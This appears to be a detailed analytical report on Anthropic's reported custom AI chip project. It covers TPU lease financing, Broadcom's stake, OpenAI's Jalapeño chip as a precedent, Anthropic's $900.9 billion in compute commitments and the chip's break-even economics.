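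The price of the first racks also supports this reading. If later racks also cost about $34.5 billion per gigawatt, $125.2 billion would pay for 3.6 gigawatts, almost exactly the amount in the April agreement. It is unclear whether the sum also covers the racks that AI XPV financed in June. Forlini dates the first Direct agreements to about the end of September, but Anthropic must have begun leasing this way earlier, because the lenders had already closed that first transaction.

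The $125.2 billion is separate from the $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for TPU capacity delivered between 2028 and 2031, as Zinner explains. However, some or all of it may be included in the $321.4 billion of leases that had not started by the end of June. Global Data Center Hub warns that the prospectus's totals overlap and cannot simply be added together.

The lease averages $25 billion a year, excluding rent for the buildings. That is almost as much as Anthropic's combined annual minimums with Google Cloud and Amazon, which average $27.5 billion.

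### Whether the sites could take Anthropic's own chip

Global Data Center Hub argues that a building leased today can take whichever chips arrive when it is finished. Fluidstack can extend its ten-year lease at Lake Mariner twice, by five years each time, so the building could house several generations of hardware. The 200,000 chips in the most detailed rumour about Anthropic's project would draw about 260 megawatts, so the site's 378 megawatts would be enough to run them, with some left for the other equipment in the racks.

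A finished hall can be hard to convert to a different chip even if it has enough total power. If a hall supplied 100 kilowatts to each of 200 TPU racks, and a rack of Anthropic's chips needed 200 kilowatts, the hall could power only 100 of the new racks, and each would need heavier cables and a larger flow of cooling liquid. Google's optical switches and the cabling between its racks might also be of little use if the new chip used a different kind of link. The substation, the main cooling plant and the building could stay. Anthropic could avoid much of this work by telling Fluidstack what its racks would need before construction was complete, but its chip team has only just begun to design them.

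Rent is a greater obstacle in the first few years. AI XPV owns the first racks, which are the lenders' security, so Anthropic can't sell them and would presumably still owe rent if it switched them off. A TPU rack that arrives in January 2027 is on lease until January 2032. If Anthropic replaced it with its own hardware in January 2029, it would have three years of payments left, or $600 million on a $1 billion lease with equal instalments. To justify the change, the new chip would have to save more than its own cost plus the remaining payments.

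Anthropic could instead reserve an empty building for its own chip, but it secures computing capacity 12 to 18 months in advance. August 2028 is the earliest plausible date for using the chip in volume. For a site opening then, Anthropic would have to choose the hardware between February and August 2027, before the first samples arrived in about October 2027. It would have to either commit to an untested chip or order TPUs.

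A delay would also be costly because Anthropic has agreed to pay for certain dedicated power and computing at some sites whether or not it uses them, plus fuel costs with no upper limit. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one data-centre company's power purchases. If a chip arrived six months late, Anthropic could run up large bills for a hall it could not yet use, and it has said that it is chronically short of computing.

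Google might object too. If Fluidstack misses rent at Lake Mariner, Google can pay it and take over the lease, or make a termination payment towards the developer's debt. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares. If Anthropic replaced the TPUs there with its own chips, Google would keep this risk but lose the benefit of having its TPUs in the building. If Google then had to take over, a hall rebuilt for another company's hardware would be worth less to it. Google could reasonably have asked for a say over which chips the site uses, although no such condition is public.

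The first in-house chips would fit best in buildings that Anthropic has not yet filled with TPUs or promised to them, and it would need to plan those halls for both TPU racks and its own. The existing TPU halls become better candidates from late 2031, when the first equipment leases expire and the buildings still have years left.

### What Broadcom could gain or lose

Broadcom's commercial interest in the chip project depends on whom Anthropic hires for it. Tan put the value of Broadcom's products at $20 billion to $30 billion for each gigawatt. Broadcom could lose most of that if Anthropic designed a chip with another partner and used it in place of one gigawatt of TPUs. Its revenue might hardly change if Anthropic hired Broadcom instead, because Broadcom could sell layout work, link circuits, packaging and perhaps whole racks for the new chip.

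The possible loss is smaller than Tan's gigawatt figures suggest. Ten gigawatts for Anthropic in 2028 would bring Broadcom at least $200 billion, nearly all of the $230 billion it expects from AI chips and networking across all customers that fiscal year. Tan's figures for all customers add up to about 30 gigawatts over two years, but the revenue forecasts for those years total $345 billion, enough for only 12 to 17 gigawatts at his prices. When an analyst raised the gap on the September call, Tan said that some data centres might not be ready in time and that Broadcom had allowed for this. So the ten gigawatts are better read as what Anthropic would like to install than as a firm order.

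Liu (2026) wrote in *Anthropic bets on in-house chips, reshaping ASIC orders*, an article in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, that the project was set to influence Anthropic's purchasing plans and could change how orders are divided among custom-chip companies. Broadcom has the most to lose from such a change, since it expects Anthropic to be its largest custom-chip customer in 2027 and 2028. It is also an obvious candidate to work on Anthropic's chip, because besides the TPU it develops custom chips for Meta and OpenAI, whose Jalapeño chip was in production by the summer.

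Anthropic would have practical reasons to choose Broadcom. Tan said that Broadcom had consistently taken TPUs from definition to production without needing to correct and remanufacture them. He has an interest in presenting that record favourably, but a second manufacturing run could delay Anthropic by six months, so even a modest reduction in that risk would be valuable. Broadcom also says it has secured the advanced wafers, memory and substrates (the layers that connect a chip to its circuit board) to meet its forecasts up to 2028, whereas a new customer working alone would have to compete for all three.

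The main argument against giving Broadcom the in-house chip is that it would add to Anthropic's dependence on the company, which already provides it with chips, a loan guarantee and credit. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these roles create "potential conflicts of interest" that could affect its access to computing, and that Broadcom's pricing and hardware decisions could limit how much Anthropic can buy. Anthropic would also have to share its plans with a company that designs chips for Google and OpenAI. MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company, is one possible alternative, because it is working with Google on the TPU 8t. Tan said Broadcom's 8i had shipped first even though MediaTek's project started earlier.

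Broadcom would keep some business even if Anthropic chose another partner. Charlie Kawwas, who runs its chip division, said that large AI companies that do not buy its accelerators still use its network switches. Broadcom would also still be bound by its guarantee on the first racks. If Anthropic's own chip made Ironwood TPUs less attractive, the racks would sell for less after a default, and Broadcom would have to pay more. But a chip that made Claude cheaper to run would also make a default less likely.

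### Broadcom's comments since August

Broadcom's September results call took place four weeks after Anthropic confirmed its chip project. No analyst asked about the chip directly, and neither Tan nor Thuener mentioned it. Vivek Arya of Bank of America came closest, asking how far Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own chips, given that cloud companies and investors pay for so much of their computing. Tan replied that both want their own computing capacity, and that they want "to create silicon that is very cost, performance optimized" and to run their own data centres as soon as they can.

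Tan evidently thinks it is normal for a company like Anthropic to want custom chips, but his remark doesn't show that Broadcom is working on one for Anthropic. He described two further generations of OpenAI's chip, but his plans for Anthropic included only TPUs.

Tan also argued on the call that a chip developed for a company's own language models will outperform any GPU, at about half the cost. Broadcom has a commercial interest in this claim, since it sells such chips and competes with Nvidia. The argument is also weaker for Anthropic than for OpenAI, because Anthropic already has TPUs. Tan rated the TPU 8i as equal to or better than Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPU, so an Anthropic chip that only beat a GPU might offer no advantage over the hardware Broadcom is about to deliver.

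Anthropic's chip project is unlikely to affect Broadcom's published forecasts, because Broadcom's fiscal 2028 ends around the beginning of November 2028, barely three months after the earliest plausible date for the chip. Broadcom did not comment when Reuters reported on the $42 billion of notes in October. It plans to publish its next results on 9 December 2026, when analysts will have another chance to ask about the chip.

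## OpenAI's chip and its other suppliers

OpenAI is about two years ahead of Anthropic in making its own chip. By the summer of 2026 it was running samples of its inference chip, Jalapeño, while still buying computing capacity from other companies. Its project is the best available evidence of how long Anthropic's might take and how suppliers treat a large customer that starts designing chips.

### From the first hires to working samples

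Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company had been working with Broadcom for 18 months (SiliconANGLE, 2025), which puts the start of the partnership around April 2024. *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), dates the start of design work to mid-2024. The chip taped out in November 2025, about 16 months after OpenAI began hiring the team.

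According to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the nine months that OpenAI cites for the design run from the first RTL code to tape-out, so they cover only the later part of this period. OpenAI presumably spent the other seven months or so recruiting engineers and choosing an architecture. The fast case for Anthropic's chip allows nine months for everything before tape-out, so it now looks too optimistic unless Anthropic's team works much faster than OpenAI's did.

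OpenAI did the core design of its Jalapeño chip itself, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). When it unveiled the chip, OpenAI (2026) said that Broadcom had prepared the design for manufacturing and supplied the networking, while Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, had worked on the boards and racks. TSMC manufactures Jalapeño, and Samsung reportedly supplies its memory, according to TrendForce's *OpenAI Says It Is Working with Samsung on Next-Gen Chips* (2026).

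| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| About April 2024 | OpenAI and Broadcom start working together |
| Mid-2024 | First hires and start of design work |
| About February 2025 | First RTL |
| 13 October 2025 | Public announcement of a plan for 10 gigawatts |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| About May 2026 | First samples reach OpenAI |
| 24 June 2026 | Unveiling of Jalapeño |
| 25 August 2026 | First published test results |
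| End of 2026 | Target for first deployment |
| 2027 | 1.3 gigawatts planned, with most production late in the year |
| 2028 | More than 5 gigawatts planned, including a second generation |
| End of 2029 | Target for completing the 10 gigawatts |

OpenAI announced its chip project only a month before tape-out, whereas Anthropic confirmed its own while still hiring. Anthropic will therefore probably take much longer to get from announcement to working chip, even if its engineers are just as quick.

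CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* dates the first Jalapeño shipments to the quarter that ended on 2 August 2026. These were presumably engineering samples, since Shan and colleagues wrote later in August that OpenAI would have only engineering samples for some time. They also reported that a revised version was already at the factory and should do about 25 per cent more work per watt. The first samples ran well, so OpenAI wanted the revision to improve the chip rather than fix a fault, but it still required a second round of manufacturing, which the fast case for Anthropic leaves out.

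OpenAI planned to install a limited number of systems by the end of 2026 and more the next year, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). After the first systems, it aimed for 100 megawatts. A rack of 128 Jalapeños and the rack of ordinary processors beside it together draw about 160 kilowatts. At that rate, 100 megawatts would run about 80,000 Jalapeños, and the 1.3 gigawatts planned for 2027 would run about a million.

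If Anthropic moved at OpenAI's pace from September 2026, it would make its first small deployment around March 2029 and reach large volumes in early 2030. That is close to May 2030, when the slower of the two cases for its chip ends. Anthropic could be somewhat faster because its engineers have better AI tools than OpenAI's had in 2025.

### How good the first chip is

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares the chip with Nvidia systems on the InferenceX benchmark, using three models whose parameters anyone can download.

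| Model | Nvidia chip | Jalapeño's peak work per kilowatt | Highest speed for one user, Jalapeño against Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 times as much | 1,459 against 535 tokens a second |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 times as much | 700 against 169 tokens a second |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 times as much | 694 against 182 tokens a second |

The figures per kilowatt use each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,400 for the GB300. Per chip, Jalapeño did 77 per cent as much work as the GB300 on Kimi and 83 per cent on DeepSeek. Jalapeño is therefore most attractive to a company that can afford more chips than it has the electricity to run, which is how Shan and colleagues describe OpenAI.

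OpenAI also published a far larger advantage over the GB300 on DeepSeek, of 104 times the work per kilowatt. That figure applies only when both systems reply to each user at 169 tokens a second, the GB300's top speed. At that speed, the GB300's total output is about 99 per cent below its peak. Few operators would run it that way, so the lower multiples in the table are a better guide to what OpenAI might save.

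Shan and colleagues watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied the numbers. The benchmark used single requests of about 8,000 tokens with answers of about 1,000, which are easier to tune for than the long, many-step sessions of AI agents. Shan and colleagues thought Nvidia's newer Rubin was a fairer comparison than the GB200 or GB300, because it uses the same generation of memory as Jalapeño. They estimated that Jalapeño produces more tokens per megawatt than Rubin and about as many per dollar.

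Jalapeño's results, unlike Rubin's, did not use speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. Shan and colleagues estimate that the technique cuts costs by a factor of three to five, so Jalapeño could have a large cost advantage once OpenAI adds it. But Nvidia's software for Rubin will also improve, and customers can already use Rubin, which AWS began renting out on 1 December 2026, a year before most of the first Jalapeños are due.

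Much of Jalapeño's speed comes from moving data over shorter distances. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Jalapeño AI ASIC unpacked*, the chip has 64 groups of circuits, each with its own portion of the memory. OpenAI's software places the data each group needs in the nearest portion, and the groups exchange results over a separate network. The chip can read 15.4 terabytes a second, about twice the rate of Google's Ironwood.

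OpenAI also uses the same chips for both phases of a request, whereas Amazon's newest system has separate chips for reading the prompt (prefill) and writing the answer (decode). If an operator reserves 40 of 100 chips for prefill and 60 for decode, and prompts then grow until each phase needs equal capacity, the 40 prefill chips become the limit and 20 decode chips sit idle. With identical chips, the operator could move ten from decode to prefill.

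Shan and colleagues conclude that Jalapeño is a general chip for language-model inference, not one that suits only OpenAI's models. OpenAI says the chip's advantage was even larger on its own most advanced models, but it published no figures for them. This suggests that a chip could be worth building for Anthropic even if it exploits nothing peculiar to Claude. A team that knows how people use language models can gain a lot from better memory and networking alone.

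OpenAI's experience writing the software is also somewhat encouraging for Anthropic. Within two months, OpenAI's engineers and its coding system, Codex, had the three test models running well, although none had been part of the original production plan. For some heavily used parts of GPT-OSS, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than code by human experts. If Claude can do the same for Anthropic's chip, adding another platform may take fewer of the scarce engineers who now tune Claude for Trainium and TPUs.

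### What OpenAI bought from other companies

OpenAI was making very large purchases while it designed Jalapeño. Its deals for chips and data centres had topped $1 trillion by October 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The table lists the main capacity plans as the companies first announced or reported them.

| Supplier | What it would provide | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | OpenAI's own chips and their networking | 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029 |
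| Nvidia | GPU systems | At least 10 gigawatts |
| AMD | GPUs | 6 gigawatts |
| Oracle | Data-centre capacity | 4.5 gigawatts |
| Amazon | Trainium | About 2 gigawatts from 2027 |

RTÉ's *OpenAI taps Broadcom to build its first AI processor* covers the Nvidia and AMD plans, and IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI and Broadcom in $10B deal to make custom AI chips* covers the Oracle plan. Oracle's data centres need chips from other companies, so its 4.5 gigawatts may overlap with other rows. Excluding Oracle, OpenAI's own chips would make up 10 of 28 gigawatts, or a little over a third. Some of these plans were far from firm. In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom had signed only a term sheet for the racks (OpenAI (2025)).

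Nvidia also planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages, as OpenAI installed AMD's GPUs and AMD's share price rose. The Broadcom deal included no investment or shares, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025), which put the cost of chips at roughly $35 billion per gigawatt. At that price, ten gigawatts of chips would cost about $350 billion.

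OpenAI and Broadcom announced their deal before working out how OpenAI would pay, The Information later reported, and the project ran into an $18 billion financing problem. Broadcom now also plans to finance OpenAI's chips through AI XPV Platform, which leases TPUs to Anthropic. Anthropic could have similar trouble paying for its own chip, because Broadcom and Google have no obvious reason to extend their guarantees to a chip that replaces TPUs.

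### How suppliers behaved once the project was public

OpenAI added suppliers after the October 2025 announcement. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model that runs on very large chips from the American company Cerebras. *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (Edwards, 2026) describes it as OpenAI's first production model on hardware other than Nvidia's. Amazon also disclosed in 2026 that OpenAI had committed to Trainium, so Amazon was willing to sell its custom chip to a company that was openly designing its own.

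Jalapeño is probably a bigger threat to Cerebras than to Nvidia, because Cerebras specialises in fast inference. The Decoder noted that OpenAI has already tested Codex-Spark on Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues saw the model take 1.2 milliseconds per token on that chip, or about 830 tokens a second, while Edwards reported more than 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras. Cerebras was still faster on these figures, though the conditions may have differed.

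When OpenAI published its test results in August, it promised to keep using accelerators from Nvidia and others widely for both training and inference. Richard Ho, who leads its hardware work, told Axios that OpenAI would need "a lot of compute" and named Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras as sources. OpenAI did not design Jalapeño for training, so it cannot replace Nvidia's chips for that work.

In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026), Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, was franker about the commercial purpose, writing that a credible choice of suppliers helps the company "maintain pricing discipline". She named Microsoft, Nvidia, AWS, AMD, Cerebras and Oracle among OpenAI's partners. She did not list Google Cloud, which OpenAI had added in 2025, though she may have left out smaller suppliers.

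These statements show that OpenAI kept its main suppliers after it unveiled its chip, but they do not show on what terms. Friar gave no prices or quantities, so the essay would not reveal a discount or a reduced order. OpenAI also had good reason to reassure its suppliers in August, when it still depended on them for almost all its computing.

At the Computex trade show in 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already argued against choosing chips on price. He said that when electricity is scarce, a data centre's revenue depends on how much work it gets from each watt, so the wrong design is a bad purchase even if it is cheap. Jalapeño's results weaken this argument as a defence of GPUs, because the chip does best on work per watt.

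Microsoft's response is more relevant to Anthropic, because Microsoft has much the same roles towards OpenAI as Amazon and Google have towards Anthropic, and it also designs accelerators. Yet Broadcom's Hock Tan named Microsoft in June as a partner in the data centres that will house Jalapeño. But Microsoft had less to lose than Amazon or Google would, because its own chip was never a large business.

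### Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta

Amazon still buys Nvidia's chips alongside its own. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Matt Garman of AWS as planning to deploy two million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years. In October, AWS was installing more than two million accelerators of all kinds a year. If that rate held, Nvidia would supply a little under half of them. In the same speech, Garman promised that Trainium4 would have five times Trainium3's memory bandwidth and reach production in the second half of 2027. Google also rents out Nvidia GPUs alongside its TPUs.

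These purchases show that a company with a good in-house chip may still buy from its suppliers. But Amazon and Google buy GPUs partly because their cloud customers ask for them, often to run software those customers wrote for Nvidia's chips. Anthropic's customers rarely care which chip runs Claude, so once its contracts allowed, Anthropic could drop a supplier far more easily than AWS could.

Shan and colleagues write that neither Microsoft's nor Meta's chip programme has succeeded so far, although both started well before OpenAI's. Microsoft announced its first Maia accelerator in November 2023 and its second only in January 2026.

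That judgement may be too harsh on Meta. Broadcom planned to begin production shipments of a new version of Meta's MTIA chip by early November 2026, according to Statementdog, and to deliver three generations by the end of 2027. Meta would use the chips for inference and for recommendations, such as which posts and advertisements to show. Although Meta announced its first MTIA in 2023, the plan comes to only 3 gigawatts through 2028, less than half of what Broadcom expects OpenAI to install in 2027 and 2028.

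### Where Anthropic's position differs

Broadcom helped OpenAI from the beginning, but Anthropic had not named a design partner when its team began work. OpenAI's Jalapeño was a new product for Broadcom that could take business from Nvidia. An Anthropic chip could instead replace TPUs that Broadcom already supplies.

Anthropic also stands to save less than OpenAI from an in-house chip. Shan and colleagues point out that part of Jalapeño's cost advantage comes from replacing Nvidia's profit margin with Broadcom's lower one. Anthropic already runs much of Claude on TPUs and Trainium, which are also custom chips, so it has some of the savings OpenAI hopes to get from Jalapeño.

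OpenAI's and Anthropic's suppliers also have different interests. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to OpenAI but do not run the main cloud marketplaces where businesses buy its models. Amazon and Google run such marketplaces for Anthropic's models, sell it custom chips and own shares in it, so they could put pressure on it in more ways than Nvidia could on OpenAI. OpenAI's Trainium order shows that Amazon tolerates a customer's chip project, but Amazon was gaining a customer in that case. No customer as large as Anthropic has yet moved work off Trainium.

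Manufacturing could also be harder for Anthropic. OpenAI chose TSMC's well-established 3-nanometre process, while Anthropic has reportedly looked at Samsung's newer 2-nanometre process. TrendForce wrote in September that the talks with Samsung were still at an early stage, which casts doubt on the July reports that Samsung had won the order. Samsung is also working with OpenAI on its next generation of chips, though neither company has specified Samsung's role. If that role includes manufacturing, Anthropic may have to compete with OpenAI for space in Samsung's factories.

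Anthropic starts with one advantage over OpenAI because it already has the software and experience to run Claude on several kinds of chip at once, and can add its own chip to them. OpenAI ran its production models only on Nvidia hardware until February 2026.

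## What an in-house chip could replace, and when

Anthropic has ordered so much computing capacity in advance that its own chip would have little to replace in its first few years. The 10 November version of its prospectus lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion of this in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

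### Why the published totals differ

Press reports have put the total between $542 billion and $900.9 billion. The first public version of the prospectus left the total blank, as Rijo noted, so journalists added up the agreements and included different ones. Forlini arrived at the lowest figure, and Kahn arrived at a higher one the same day. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the total at roughly $800 billion two days later. Anthropic then filled in the total in the prospectus.

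| Date in 2026 | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October (Forlini) | $542 billion to $567 billion | $417 billion of agreements starting in 2026 and 2027, plus $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 |
| 26 October (Kahn) | Up to $750 billion | At least $475 billion of cloud purchases, plus chip leases |
| 28 October (Mowshowitz) | Roughly $800 billion | Computing commitments in the first public version |
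| 2 November (Anthropic) | $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases signed by then |
| 10 November (Anthropic) | $900.9 billion | The same, updated |

Kahn's figure for cloud purchases includes at least $389.9 billion from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. That equals the sum of the amounts in the October filing, counting Google's earlier minimum of $114.5 billion and the full $120.5 billion that Forlini reports for SpaceX. The other $275 billion or so matches the $125.2 billion TPU lease plus $150 billion, the top of the range for later TPU capacity, although Kahn does not break it down.

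Anthropic leaves that later capacity out of its total because the price is not fixed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) puts all its estimates of this kind at a combined $150 billion to $175 billion. Adding them would raise the total above $1 trillion.

The official total also includes some money that Anthropic may never have to pay. According to Radar Digital, $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion came from agreements with termination rights that could already be used, or with conditions still to be met, such as a supplier finding finance or a site. The TPUs leased through Broadcom are also somewhat uncertain. According to The Next Web (2026), Broadcom told regulators in April that the planned 3.5 gigawatts depended on Anthropic's continued commercial success.

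The cloud minimums are much firmer. Anthropic's minimums with Google ($121.3 billion), Amazon ($110.0 billion) and Microsoft ($44.9 billion) add up to $276.2 billion, about 31 per cent of the total. The Microsoft commitment runs from November 2026 to June 2033, according to Sean.

### The payment schedule and the chip's timetable

The table shows the obligations alongside the estimated dates for the chip. The yearly averages spread payments evenly across each period, though the real payments will probably rise and fall.

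| Period | Payments due | Average per year | Likely stage of the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion | Design; tape-out in June 2027 at the earliest |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion | Samples, then volume use between August 2028 and May 2030 |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | $30 billion | Later generations |

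On these assumptions, Anthropic will have paid about $170 billion of its obligations in the fast case, and about $370 billion in the slower one, before the chip is in volume use. It will still owe most of the rest after that.

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $39 billion at an annual rate. Its obligations from late 2027 to 2030 average three times that annual rate. The first in-house chips would therefore be useful mainly if Anthropic needed more capacity than those obligations cover.

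Anthropic may well need more computing capacity than it has ordered. In December 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company planned around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it could still pay its bills if demand was weak. If its commitments still followed that rule, demand would exceed them about nine times out of ten. Anthropic has signed far larger contracts since then and may have become less cautious, but Mowshowitz also expects its orders to fall short.

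The chip is therefore partly a bet that demand for Claude will keep rising quickly. If demand slumped, Anthropic would be paying for rented capacity it could not fill and would have no use for more chips.

The obligations leave much more room for an in-house chip from 2031. They average about $30 billion a year from then on, which is less than Anthropic spends now, though they will probably be higher in the early 2030s and lower in the 2040s. A second or third generation of the chip could replace far more than the first.

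### Why a cheaper chip cannot reduce a bill already owed

Suppose, using invented figures, that Anthropic must pay a supplier $100 million for a block of capacity next year, even if it doesn't use the capacity. In this example, Anthropic's own chips could do the same work for $80 million, including the cost of making, housing and powering them.

| What Anthropic does | Owed to suppliers | Cost of its own chips | Total |
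|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the rented block | $100 million | none | $100 million |
| Moves the work to its own chips | $100 million | $80 million | $180 million |
| Needs twice as much and rents a second block | $200 million | none | $200 million |
| Needs twice as much and uses its own chips for the extra work | $100 million | $80 million | $180 million |

The chip is 20 per cent cheaper in every case, but it costs Anthropic an extra $80 million when it replaces capacity that Anthropic already has to pay for. It saves $20 million when it replaces a purchase that Anthropic has not yet made. If Anthropic moved customers' requests to its own chips and gave the rented ones to researchers who needed them, the last row would apply, because Anthropic's total use would have grown.

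The cloud minimums are a little more flexible than this because they commit Anthropic to spending sums of money, not to buying fixed blocks of capacity. Anthropic can move spending above a minimum to another chip unless it has separately promised that spending. It might also reach a minimum early. If it spent $20 billion a year with AWS from May 2026, it would reach $110 billion around November 2031, more than four years before the agreement ends, and could then shift all its later AWS spending. Yearly minimums would prevent this, and the published terms do not make clear whether the contract includes them.

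### The purchases still open

SpaceX's contracts are the first large ones due to end. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic signed up for as much as $120.5 billion of capacity on SpaceX's Nvidia GPUs through 2029, or more than $30 billion a year. According to InterCapital, one agreement worth up to $45 billion has a 90-day exit clause for either side, though the later agreements may be stricter. Anthropic could have its own chip in volume by early 2030, when it needs to renew or replace this capacity. Replacing GPUs could also save more than replacing TPUs or Trainium, because the price of a GPU includes Nvidia's high profit margin.

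An in-house chip has less room to replace the TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 because Anthropic has agreed to buy it, though the final bill still depends on how much the providers deliver and at what cost. The first Broadcom equipment leases end in late 2031. Microsoft's minimum commitments end in June 2033, Google's in July 2033, and Amazon's in April 2036.

The first in-house chips could not replace much of this. The most detailed rumour is of a first run of about 200,000 chips. Design & Reuse calls this a low volume and takes it as a sign that Anthropic is testing whether the project is viable. The chips would draw about 260 megawatts. At the price of the first TPU racks leased through Broadcom, equivalent hardware would cost about $9 billion, or a little under $2 billion a year over five years. That is roughly a twentieth of Anthropic's yearly spending with SpaceX, before counting buildings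 and power.

If the chip is for inference only, it cannot take over the main training runs. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. A chip that handled all the customer work at that level and cut its cost by 20 per cent would save just under $1 billion a year. It could save more by also generating rollouts for research, and both savings should be far larger by 2029.

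### How much spending the chip must replace

Jon Peddie Research estimates that designing a chip costs close to $500 million "per cycle", so Anthropic would have to pay this again for each new generation. If the chip saved 20 per cent on the purchases it replaced, Anthropic would recover $500 million after replacing $2.5 billion of purchases. Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure every 23 days in the third quarter of 2026.

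The saving is the difference between the price of buying capacity and what Anthropic would spend to make, house and run its own chips. For example, capacity that costs $100 to buy might cost Anthropic $80 to provide itself, including $40 for manufacturing. If manufacturing then costs 25% more than expected, the saving falls by half, from $20 to $10.

Delay hurts Anthropic because it may have to pay for data halls and power it cannot yet use, and because its suppliers' chips get better or cheaper in the meantime. The table uses an assumed cost of $300 million for a six-month delay. All the figures in the table except the $500 million are invented.

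| Case | Up-front cost | Cost of $100 of bought capacity, then of Anthropic's own | Saving | Spending to replace before breaking even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | $500 million | $100, $80 | 20% | $2.5 billion |
| Manufacturing costs a quarter more | $500 million | $100, $90 | 10% | $5 billion |
| The chip is barely cheaper | $500 million | $100, $95 | 5% | $10 billion |
| Six months late | $800 million | $100, $80 | 20% | $4 billion |
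| Six months late, and bought capacity becomes 10% cheaper | $800 million | $90, $80 | 11% | $7.2 billion |
| The same delay and price fall, with manufacturing a quarter dearer | $800 million | $90, $90 | none | Never |

If the first run replaced $9 billion of spending, it would recover the up-front cost in every case except the third and the last. At the full 20 per cent, it would save $1.8 billion, more than three times the design cost. Half a billion dollars is therefore a fairly small risk for a company of Anthropic's size. The larger risk is that the chip turns out no cheaper than what Anthropic can buy, because making more of them would not help.

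What an in-house chip could replace depends on what Anthropic pays now. Burke (2026), in *Is Anthropic’s $100 Billion Pact for AWS Silicon a Bargain*, estimates that Anthropic gets Trainium capacity for about $20 billion a gigawatt, compared with $40 billion to $50 billion for the most advanced data centres. An in-house chip could hardly beat that price, because OpenAI's chips alone were expected to cost roughly $35 billion a gigawatt. But Burke appears to have divided the minimum spending of $100 billion by the maximum capacity of five gigawatts, so the real price is probably higher.

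Anthropic started the project knowing the real price, which suggests that it expects a saving or some other benefit. Before Anthropic confirmed the project, Liu (2026) suggested in *Anthropic's reported chip plans with Samsung could ease inference costs* that the aim was cheaper inference rather than the highest performance. In these calculations, a modest chip that was reliably cheap would do better than a very fast one that arrived late.

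### Bargaining power at renewal

Anthropic could recover the design cost without deploying any chips if the project helped it negotiate lower prices. A 0.4 per cent discount on $125 billion of TPU capacity would save $500 million. Anthropic's chip team will be working while the final cost of that capacity is not yet settled, and it may have working samples when the SpaceX contracts come up for renewal. Anthropic cannot expect a similar discount on the $276.2 billion of cloud minimums, because it has already signed those contracts.

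But the number of chips Anthropic can make limits how much leverage it gains by threatening to use them. If it wanted five gigawatts from Google and could supply 0.3 gigawatts itself, Google would risk losing only the 0.3 and would have little reason to discount the rest. Google and Amazon can also find other buyers while accelerators are scarce. And Anthropic already plays the suppliers of Trainium, TPUs and two makes of GPU against one another, so another option adds less leverage than it would for a company with a single supplier.

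A small discount from its suppliers still seems likely enough to matter, because even a fraction of one per cent would pay for the design. Anthropic's bargaining position would improve a great deal once it could show good test results, as OpenAI did with Jalapeño in August. Poor results would weaken that position, since suppliers would know that Anthropic had to keep buying from them.

### What Anthropic and its suppliers learn from each other

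Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and "gain insight" into its business that would help them compete with it. An in-house chip would give Anthropic some capacity that no cloud company could divert to its own models. Even 260 megawatts would help in a severe shortage, but Anthropic would still depend on its suppliers for nearly everything else.

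The chip would only partly address the second warning. A company that rents out computing can see how much a customer uses and when it expands, whichever chips are in the racks. Anthropic can already hide some of this from cloud companies by running leased TPUs in its own data centres under Anthropic Direct. With its own chip, Anthropic could also prepare hardware for future models without describing those models to a competitor.

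A chip team could also help Anthropic make a stronger case for changes to Trainium. Anthropic can already tell Annapurna that Claude would benefit from a new number format. With its own designers, it could also write the circuit, measure the space and power it needs, and share the results. If the format cut memory traffic by a quarter and took up one per cent of the chip, Annapurna would find it much harder to refuse. Amazon has reason to consider such requests because Anthropic is already a co-development partner and Claude uses most Trainium capacity, according to Burke.

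On the other hand, Anthropic might prefer to keep its best ideas for its own chip, because anything Annapurna adopts will also help OpenAI. And if Amazon barred engineers who had seen its plans from working on Anthropic's chip, Anthropic's Trainium specialists and chip designers could not easily pool what they know. Anthropic may gain more from making precise requests to Google, because it appears to have little say in TPU design today.

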